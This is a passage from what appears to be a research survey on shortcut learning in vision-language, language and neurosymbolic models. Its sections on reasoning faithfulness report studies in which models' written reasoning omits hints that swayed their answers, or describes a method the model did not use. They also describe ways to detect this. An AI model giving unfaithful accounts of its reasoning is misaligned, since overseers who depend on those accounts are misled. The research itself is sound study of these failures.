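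The researchers propose that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, the question leads it to form something like a false image, which it then describes. Cleaning up the wording of benchmarks would address only the first cause. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer. They leave this hypothesis for future intervention experiments to test.

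### Training a medical model to depend on the image

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tried to train a model to rely less on text. For each medical image, they found another that looked similar but had a different right answer. Their model, CORAL, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.5 if it changed its answer when they swapped the images. A model that relied only on the question would never earn the extra reward.

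The researchers compared CORAL with the model it started from and with a version that another project had trained on medical images by rewarding only correct answers. The test had 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. For the shuffled condition, they cut each image into squares and rearranged the squares.

| Model | Real image | Shuffled image | No image | Same answer for real and shuffled images |
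|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 56.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 58.8% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the starting model, and the share of questions it got right with the shuffled image but wrong with the real one fell from 14% to 6%. However, it repeated its answer on shuffled images more often than the starting model did. Its accuracy without an image also rose by 16 points, so the real image added only 12.5 points, down from 22. Some of that change could be because CORAL declines to answer less often when there is no image. Still, these results do not show that CORAL depends on the image more than the starting model does. Zafar and colleagues report the repeated answers as an unfavourable result and call the method incomplete. Some of the test benchmarks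 were also sources of training material, which could have raised accuracy.

A weakness of this reward is that a model receives it for any change of answer, even from one wrong answer to another. The model can therefore be rewarded for reacting to an irrelevant difference between the two images. Rewarding the model only when it answers correctly for both images would be stricter.

In a separate comparison, replacing an image with a similar one lowered models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The large drop on general benchmarks is strong evidence that these models use the image for many everyday questions. On the medical benchmarks, they either relied on the text or could not distinguish the two images.

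### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has a higher expected loss than the best model overall by exactly

$$H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V) = I(A;V\mid Q).$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the information the image adds beyond the question. Suppose the answer to a certain type of question is "no" 90% of the time. A model that always assigns 90% to "no" has an average loss of 0.33, while one that reads every image perfectly has a loss of zero. If the answers were evenly split, a model that ignored the image would have a loss of at least 0.69. The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less a model can reduce its loss by using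 the image.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues therefore showed the model each training question with its real image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline to answer. In an earlier training stage, they had taught the model to match questions with their images.

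Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of invalid images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. An automatic judge produced these figures, and checks against human labels suggest that it overestimates mirages. The main drawback was that models sometimes refused to answer when the image was valid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused on 14.8% of valid images on average, up from 2.6%. In the worst run, on another model, the refusal rate on valid images was 44.3%.

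The researchers repeated the second training stage with some examples left out to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the share of mirages for each kind of invalid image.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, other kind | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
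| Valid and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on valid images alone made mirages almost universal, which supports the claim that the usual training objective contributes to the problem. Adding blank images fixed only the response to blank images. A model trained to report missing images may therefore still describe the wrong patient's X-ray, and OpenAI's low rate on missing charts does not rule this out.

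Declining to answer is also a different skill from reading an unusual picture correctly. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers follow changes in an image, the trained model scored 56.7% and the original model 56.2%, a difference well within sampling error.

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and separately check whether the image matches the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) does this with a frozen CLIP model. The 14 models tested produced mirages in 57.3–75.0% of cases, and withholding answers when the image failed the check reduced this to 7.5%. Such a filter can stop an answer about the wrong image, but it doesn't help a model count the legs correctly when asked about a picture of a five-legged dog.

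### A test that could settle the question

None of these tests is sufficient alone. A model may do well without images because the question gives away the answer, and may fail on an altered image because the change is hard to see. A better test would ask the same question about several versions of the same picture:

1. In the original, a dog has four legs and the right answer is 4.
2. In an altered version, the dog clearly has five legs and the right answer is 5.
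3. In a control version, an editor redraws one of the four legs without changing the number. The right answer is still 4.
4. In a fourth version, another dog lies behind a wall with its legs hidden, and the model should say that it cannot tell.
5. With no image, the model should say that the image is missing.

A model would get credit for a question only if it answered all five versions correctly. A model that always answered "4" would fail the second version, and one that reacted to traces of editing would fail the third. A model guessing among four options would get both of the first two right only 6% of the time. The pictures would have to be new, unpublished and easy for people, and the prompts could not mention the usual answer or the possibility of a trick.

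Existing studies cover parts of this design. Ahmed and colleagues used real, blank and wrong images but did not alter the evidence within a picture. PriVE-Bench did alter that evidence, but it always supplied an image. The full test would show whether answers follow the visible evidence in the situations it covers. To learn why a model failed, researchers would still have to intervene in its internal workings, as Alzahrani and colleagues did with attention.

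## Do language models answer from meaning or from wording?

The wording of a question can give away the answer even when a model is supposed to look at a picture. When the whole input is text, researchers have to separate what a sentence means from the words and patterns that usually accompany a particular answer. They first did this with natural language inference, where a model that answers correctly without seeing the premise cannot be reasoning from it.

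### Clues left by the people who wrote the data

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35% on either dataset.

The clues came from how people wrote the examples. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. They could quickly contradict a premise by writing "nobody", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which rules out most other activities. For a hypothesis that might be true, workers often added a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example had puppies running "to catch a stick". Researchers call such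 patterns *annotation artefacts*.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models relied on these clues by splitting the test questions into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The clues may not explain the whole gap, because the second group may also contain harder inferences. The model must also have used something besides the classifier's clues, since a model that used only those would have scored close to zero on the second group.

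Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two answers. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a harder dataset on which hypothesis-only models did poorly. But in its later rounds, RoBERTa, then a strong model, did little better with both sentences than with the hypothesis alone.

### HANS and its three heuristics

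A model can also read both sentences but ignore how their words fit together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for this with a dataset called HANS, and its title became a common name for the problem. HANS targets three rules of thumb that each treat a certain kind of hypothesis as implied by the premise.

| Heuristic | Hypotheses it accepts | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | MultiNLI examples for and against |
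|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 |

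Like the background in Waterbirds, the heuristics usually predict the right answer: they are correct in 89% to 95% of the MultiNLI examples to which they apply. The exceptions are weak evidence against them. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to lexical overlap, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could get those right with a second shortcut about negation.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model. All four almost always answered that the premise implied the hypothesis. They therefore scored nearly 100% where a heuristic worked and mostly below 10% where it failed, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

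Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that it probably had the grammatical information, but that it had not learned from MultiNLI how to use it for inference. This fits the view that models can learn a concept without relying on it. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and did equally well whether the heuristics worked or failed.

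Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of its original size, largely fixed the problem on HANS. The improvement extended to some kinds of sentence that the researchers had held back, but not to others. When the only passive sentences in the added examples were ones that did not imply their hypotheses, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that did, so it may have replaced one shortcut with another.

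### How later models did on HANS

BERT's weakness is still easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. The paper's method, which automatically searches for shortcuts and corrects for them in training, raised the second score to 54.3%, little better than chance.

A better pretrained model can avoid the heuristic without special data. According to *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), the newer DeBERTa-v3 was also trained on MultiNLI and scored 98.5% on HANS's lexical-overlap examples. MultiNLI's skewed examples can therefore lead a model to adopt the heuristic, but they don't always do so.

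Large language models can attempt the task without such training. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, asking first for a direct answer and then for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the models' accuracy on examples where each heuristic fails, with the direct answer first.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
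| GPT-4 | 100.0% → 100.0% | 73.5% → 61.3% | 80.0% → 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% → 94.6% | 48.6% → 56.3% | 47.2% → 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.8% → 77.3% | 58.3% → 59.3% | 40.2% → 35.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 42.2% → 74.6% | 6.0% → 56.8% | 0.8% → 41.7% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Llama 2 improved greatly on examples where the heuristics fail, but its accuracy on examples where they work fell from 96–100% to 52–60%. Its average accuracy across both kinds of example went from 57.3% to 56.5%. The model no longer answered "implies" almost every time, but it had not become better at inference.

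Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, found that written reasoning often lowered accuracy. They gave each model eight worked examples. On cases where the heuristics fail, adding an analysis of the sentences to these examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 64% to 58% and that of text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, from 91% to 57%. It raised the accuracy of CodeLlama, a model trained heavily on program code, from 69% to 79%. The effect of writing out steps evidently depends on the model and the prompt.

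*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and found that larger size and examples both improved their scores. Very small models can still fail. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), about the same as guessing.

Language models can also rely on whether a conclusion is plausible instead of whether it follows logically. The two can differ, since a valid argument may have an absurd conclusion and an invalid argument may have a true one. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models' judgements with both validity and plausibility. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the best, and its answers matched plausibility about as often as chance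 would predict, as expected of a model that ignored plausibility. Llama 3.2 3B's answers matched plausibility more often than validity, by 14.5 points.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

HANS tests whether overlapping words mislead a model. A sentence's grammatical pattern can also mislead it, if that pattern usually appears with one subject area in the training data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a trained model "Where is Paris located?" and it answered "France". When they replaced the words but kept the order of parts of speech, to make "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", the model still answered "France".

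That example alone cannot show which cue the model used, because it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. Shaib and colleagues therefore built a dataset of Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these sentences. Then they tested each fact with its familiar pattern and with a pattern from another subject area. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with the familiar pattern, then with the other one. The example questions only illustrate the kinds of change.

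| Change to the prompt | Illustration | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
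| New sentence structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the pattern came from another area, and the drop was slightly larger for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the smallest one. Larger models handled a new sentence structure better, but only when it came from the right area.

The best evidence that the pattern can override meaning comes from the antonym prompts, which changed or reversed the sense of the original. The models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. But the fine-tuned models rarely gave the expected answer to prompts made of random words, which counts against reading the Paris example as evidence that the pattern alone is enough to produce an answer.

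The dataset also made the pattern unusually useful, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences that stated only that two things were associated. A sentence linking Paris to something else could call for a country or a continent, and often only the pattern indicated which one the researchers wanted. The experiment shows that models of all three sizes readily learn such a cue, but not how often they learn one from ordinary training data.

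To look for the problem in existing models, the researchers used prompts from a public instruction dataset. For each item, they counted a prompt's pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms. On a task of classifying text as positive or negative, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 with familiar patterns and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

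Sorting prompts by whether the model succeeded on them weakens this comparison. A prompt that confused the model for any reason would count as unfamiliar, and a near-copy of it would probably confuse the model again. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the dataset. They also tested no reasoning models.

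### Reworded and renumbered mathematics problems

Mathematics problems suit this kind of test because an experimenter can change the names and numbers and still know the right answer. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school questions, into templates and generated 50 variants of each. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning abilities. In a further test, adding one irrelevant clause that looked relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%.

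Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a statistically significant change in only eight. One reason for caution is that there are only 100 original problems. A model that would get 80% of such problems right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on 100 of them. All the models were also tested on the same originals, so if those happened to be easier than their variants, many models would score lower on the variants for that same reason, and their agreement would look like stronger evidence than it is.

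The variants were in fact harder in one respect, because they contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n.$$

Adding the base-10 logarithms of a problem's numbers gives a score of 1.3 + 0.7 = 2 for 20 pencils at 5 dollars each, and 4 for 200 pencils at 50 dollars each. Allowing for this difference removed half of the remaining significant effects. Five of the eight affected models also stopped showing a significant drop under every alternative prompt format, including those where they wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. A drop that misses statistical significance may still be real, but the retest leaves much less support for a general claim about language models.

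Other alterations produced clearer losses. GSM-Plus contains eight variants of each problem, each changed in one way, such as new wording, different numbers or a different operation. According to *Adaptive Multi-Expert Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Routing and Uncertainty-Guided Aggregation* (2026), GPT-4 scored 93.3% on the original problems and 85.6% on GSM-Plus. MetaMath-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, fell from 66.7% to 44.4%.

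*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the 100 original problems in GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests. Some tests reworded the problem, added typos or changed the layout. Others added irrelevant material or conflicting instructions, or made the problem unanswerable. The stronger of the four models, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled changes of wording and layout well, which counts against the idea that they merely recognised familiar sentences.

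All four models did badly when given conflicting instructions or problems with an impossible premise. The conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild wrong suggestion to a fake administrator's command, pushed every model below 80% of its normal accuracy, though part of that drop may reflect obedience rather than poor reasoning. When a premise was impossible, the models calculated an answer instead of pointing this out, much as vision-language models describe images they never received. They were better at noticing that a problem left out essential information. The study dates from August 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the best systems available by then.

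### How models add

A model's trouble with larger numbers may or may not be a failure of reasoning, depending on whether the model has a general method for addition or has only memorised sums. Researchers have looked for such a method by tracing which parts of a network produce the answer and changing those parts to see the effect.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that they had trained on addition with a wrap-around, like hours on a clock. The network had learned a general method. It represented numbers as positions on circles and combined them with trigonometric identities such as

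$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b.$$

On a circle with ten positions, 6 lies at 216° and 9 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°. The digit there is 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15.

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found a less unified method in several large language models. Many neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raised the scores of matching answers. Their combined effect was usually enough to produce the correct sum, though no single neuron could do so alone. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported signs of the circular method in language models of similar size. The two accounts may partly describe the same computation, since a number's last digit determines its position on a circle of ten.

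Partial rules of this kind are not necessarily shortcuts. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so a rule that uses them does not rely on a spurious correlation. But even if each rule is sound, a collection of rules can fail on problems outside the ranges they handle.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a similar split in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total and another found its last digit. An estimate of 88 to 97 and a last digit of 5 together give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its explanation was the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

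### Three claims about written reasoning

Claude's explanation described a valid way to reach the right answer, but the model had not used that method. When a model writes out its reasoning, people can easily confuse three claims that need different tests.

| Claim | A test that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The answer is right | Compare it with a known answer, on new problems as well as familiar ones |
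| The stated steps are valid | Check every step by itself, without giving credit for the final answer |
| The stated steps produced the answer | Change or remove a step, or the suspected real cause, and see whether the answer changes |

A model can give a right answer with invalid reasoning steps. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged syllogisms and explained its decisions. When long random symbols replaced ordinary words, all of its decisions were correct, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that GPT-5 judged 256 syllogisms in each format and that the explanations were diagrams. Some errors may therefore reflect trouble drawing diagrams, and these would not show that the decisions rested on bad logic.

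The gap between answer scores and reasoning scores can be much wider on hard problems. On the most difficult set in *LogiNumSynth* (2025), which mixes logic with arithmetic, GPT-5 mini scored 54.8% for its answers and 23.2% for its reasoning. Grading only the answers would have missed much of the faulty reasoning.

The third claim is harder to test. Mueller and colleagues partly tested it by having models turn statements into questions and write their analysis of each sentence as program variables. This let them check separately whether the analysis was correct and whether the final question matched it. Models with more accurate analyses also followed them more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But an answer can match the analysis without depending on it, as it would if the model had produced the answer first and then written an analysis to fit.

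Editing a model's written reasoning steps gives more direct evidence. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then let the model finish. The effect on the answers varied widely between tasks. A changed answer shows that the model used the edited text, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may not have used the steps or may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

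### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also deliberately influence a model's answer and test whether the model reports that influence. They ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether biased prompts changed the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they gave the models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A, and the models then chose A more often on new questions. In another, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The models justified the wrong answers on other grounds. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias in the prompt.

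Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, mentioned hints more often but still left out most of them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

These experiments show that written reasoning can omit a factor that changed the answer, but the written steps may still have had an effect. For example, a hint might lead a model to try one option first, and the model might then keep or reject that option based on its calculations. The percentages don't apply to reasoning in general, because each study chose cases where an outside influence had changed the answer.

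### Confidence that rises too early

A model's internal confidence may show that it settled on an answer before reasoning, even when its text does not. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this idea in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026), using three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They count a response as *shortcut reasoning* if the model answers correctly with a hint and incorrectly without it.

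They used two kinds of hint. The explicit one attributed the right answer to a Stanford professor. For the hidden one in mathematics, the right answer appeared as the question's number, and they first trained the models on such questions until they exploited the pattern. Their detection method, ConfLens, works as follows:

1. Split the written reasoning into steps.
2. After each step, interrupt the model and make it begin its final answer.
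3. Measure how strongly it favours particular continuations at that point.
4. Plot this confidence against progress through the reasoning, and use the area under the curve as the score.

If $p_i$ is the probability of continuation $i$, confidence is

$$C = \sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The score is zero when the model is certain of one continuation, −0.33 when it gives two continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%, and −0.69 when it gives them equal probabilities. A model scores higher if it is nearly certain from the first step than if its confidence builds gradually.

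Zhang and colleagues compared this with GPT-4o, which checked the reasoning for signs of a shortcut. The table gives the range across the three models. AUC measures how well the score separates shortcut responses from faithful ones, and F1 combines precision and recall.

| Task and hint | ConfLens, AUC | ConfLens, F1 | GPT-4o reading the text, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit | 0.78–0.83 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 |
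| Mathematics, hidden | 0.86–0.94 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Code, explicit | 0.64–0.71 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Code, hidden | 0.69–0.77 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 |

Confidence was a better guide to shortcuts than the text in every row, most clearly for hidden hints. But the result for explicit hints in code is weak. A detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.67 if half the responses were shortcuts. Answers to code questions are also longer, and ConfLens measures confidence only where the answer begins.

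The definition can mislabel responses when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. For example, a model that ignores the hint and gets a question right 30% of the time will, by chance, be right with the hint and wrong without it in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of paired attempts. Asking both versions many times and comparing the success rates would reduce this problem. The definition also misses cases where the model copies the hint but could have solved the problem without it.

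A model can also be confident early without relying on a hint. A capable model may be able to get 56 for 7 times 8 without any written steps, and include them only because someone asked for them. Replacing the right hint with a wrong one would help to distinguish this case from reliance on the hint, because a model that can get the answer by itself should still give 56, while one that relies on the hint should change its answer.

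## Does a symbolic layer make the learned concepts the intended ones?

In a hybrid system, the designers write the rules, but training determines what the symbols mean. A programmer can name one symbol "red light" and another "pedestrian", but the neural network learns which pictures activate them, usually from training data that label only the final answers. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong link between symbols and things (a wrong grounding) that still yields right answers under the given rules.

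Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formal definition. Let $X$ be the input, $G$ its true concepts and $C$ the concepts that the system reports. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average log-probability that the system gives to the right training answers. A system with weights $\theta$ has learned a reasoning shortcut if

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}) \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C\mid X)\neq p^*(G\mid X),$$

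where $p^*(G\mid X)$ is the true distribution of the concepts. No other weights fit the training answers better, so further training on them cannot correct the mistake. This is underspecification again, but here even the right rules leave the concepts undecided.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that satisfy their rules trivially from systems that give the symbols a consistent but unintended meaning. For example, a network trained mainly to obey "if there is a pedestrian, stop" could do so by never reporting a pedestrian. This is no longer enough once the training data include the right actions, but the network can still use its symbols with a consistent wrong meaning.

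### Counting the ways to read four digits

Digit addition is simple enough that we can count every possible grounding. A 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues uses two training examples: pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. Suppose the network reads each picture separately and always assigns the same number to the same shape, but that number can be anything from 0 to 9.

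1. From 4 + 5 = 9, the network can read the shape "4" as any of ten numbers. The reading of "5" must then make up the difference to 9, so there are 10 possibilities.
2. From 3 + 2 = 5, it can read "3" as any number from 0 to 5, which fixes the reading of "2". That gives 6 possibilities. The two examples share no shapes, so together they allow 10 × 6 = 60 readings.
3. Now add the example 4 + 3 = 7. If the network reads "3" as $t$, it must read "2" as $5-t$, "4" as $7-t$ and "5" as $9-(7-t)=2+t$. All of these are single digits for every $t$ from 0 to 5, so 6 readings remain.
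4. Finally, add 2 + 2 = 4. The network must now read "2" as 2, which makes $t$ equal to 3 and leaves only the intended reading.

These are the six readings that remain after the third step:

| Shape "2" | Shape "3" | Shape "4" | Shape "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Each wrong row shifts the odd digits by some amount and the even digits by the same amount in the opposite direction. The first three examples each add an odd digit to an even one, so the shifts cancel and the sum stays correct. More pictures of the same pairs would not rule out the wrong rows, but a single example that adds two twos would.

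The wrong readings also generalise in a misleading way. A system that had learned the fifth row would add 2 and 5 correctly, because it would read them as 1 and 6, although it had never seen that pair. But it would answer 4 for 2 + 4 and 10 for 3 + 5.

### Pedestrians and red lights

A better choice of training pairs removed the problem in the addition example, but sometimes no choice of examples can. One example is a driving system with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go". Of the four possible situations, the right action is "go" when there is neither, and "stop" when there is only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both.

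An unrestricted network can label each of the three "stop" situations as any of the three without changing the action, so $3^3 = 27$ groundings fit perfectly, and 26 of them are wrong. One wrong grounding swaps pedestrians and red lights, and another labels the scene as a red light whenever either is present.

The count assumes that the training data already contain every combination. Pedestrians and red lights could appear equally often and independently of each other, and all 27 groundings would still fit. Balancing the data removes the advantage of relying on the background in Waterbirds, but it does not help here because the ambiguity comes from the rule, in which the two concepts are interchangeable.

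The confusion does no harm until someone changes the rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the learned concepts to an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance follows its new rule exactly and drives on. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) uses a similar case to argue that a correct answer does not show that a system interpreted its symbols as the user intended.

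### Four causes in one formula

Both counts are instances of a theorem in Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper. Let $\alpha$ be a grounding, which turns the true concepts $g$ into reported ones, and let $\beta$ be the rules, which turn concepts into an answer. The number of groundings that fit is

$$\sum_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}.$$

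The theorem assumes that each input determines its true concepts and that these determine a single right answer. It counts only groundings that always map the same true concepts to the same reported ones. The intended grounding always adds one to the count, and any others counted are shortcuts.

The formula contains the four causes that the paper identifies:

- The rules are $\beta$. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule $y = 2c_1 + c_2$ gives a different answer for every combination and allows no shortcut. The rule "$c_1$ or $c_2$" gives the same answer for three of the four.
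- The data determine which $g$ the grounding has to get right. The pair of twos was such an addition.
- The loss determines the condition inside the braces. A further training objective can exclude groundings that the answers alone would allow.
- The network's design determines $\mathcal{A}$, the set of groundings it can learn.

If the network is unrestricted and the data are complete, each answer that can come from $M$ combinations of concepts multiplies the number of groundings that fit the data by $M^M$. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, apply this to the parity of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Each of the two answers can come from four combinations, so $4^4\times4^4 = 65{,}536$ groundings fit.

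### What can and cannot be guaranteed

Researchers call the correct concepts *non-identifiable* if the training answers do not single them out. This happens whenever the rules give the same answer for different combinations of concepts and nothing else restricts the network. Even with infinite, error-free data, several solutions would then fit equally well.

Yang and colleagues also proved in 2024 that, under the same two conditions, there is always a network with zero loss on the answers and infinite loss on the concepts, so low error on the answers cannot guarantee low error on the concepts. The concept loss is infinite because the network can give the true concept a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The theorem shows only that such a network exists, and training might still produce a better one.

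Restricting the network makes guarantees possible. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) studied systems that apply one network separately to each of $k$ objects, such as digits. They required the rules to give different answers for $k$ copies of one concept and $k$ copies of another. Addition passes this test, since 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 differ. With enough examples, a low error on the answers then guarantees a low error on the concepts, of order

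$$\text{concept error} \lesssim (\text{answer error})^{1/k}.$$

Roughly, the exponent arises because a network that misreads twos as threes in a fraction $e$ of cases will misread both digits of a pair of twos, and so get the sum wrong, in about $e^2$ of cases. With two digits, an answer error of 1% is therefore compatible with a concept error of about 10%. The guarantee also depends on the data containing pairs of the same digit. The first three sums in the counting example contain no repeated digit, and they left six readings open even though one network read every shape.

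Marconato and colleagues also describe a positive result for less restricted designs in their survey. If the formula above gives no shortcuts, a system that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts. This requires the earlier assumptions and one more, that a system cannot become more confident in an answer by hedging between concepts that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog and semantic loss satisfy the added assumption.

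### Symmetry in the rules

A model can swap pedestrians and red lights without breaking the stopping rule, because the rule is symmetrical. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use this kind of symmetry as a test in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. For groundings that give each concept its own symbol, they check whether swapping two symbols in a valid grounding produces another valid one. If it does, the rules allow a shortcut.

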